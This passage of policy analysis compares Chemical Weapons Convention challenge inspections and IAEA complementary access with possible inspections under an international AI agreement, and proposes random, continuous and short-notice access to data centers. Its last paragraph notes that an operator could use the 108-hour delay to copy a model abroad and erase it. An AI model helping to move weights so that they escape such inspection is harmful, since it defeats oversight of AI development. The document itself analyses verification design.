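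The Chemical Weapons Convention has also been slow to adapt. Its members first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, more than a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England. A list of chips or a limit on computing operations would need revision at least every year, because the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

For undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at any place in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. On paper, this is stronger than the Additional Protocol, which lets a state offer an alternative.

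No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to accuse another state openly, may have to reveal its intelligence, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the other state to demand an inspection in return. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stocks for destruction. No state requested a challenge inspection there even after OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine.

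The IAEA does better here because its own staff ask for complementary access, so no government has to accuse another. An AI agreement could combine random visits to ordinary data centers, continuous monitoring of the largest, and short-notice access at the agency's request.

The inspection timetable would also have to change. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site. It is hard to clean a chemical plant completely in that time, but the operator of a data center could copy a 2-terabyte model to another country, erase the original and return every chip to permitted work.
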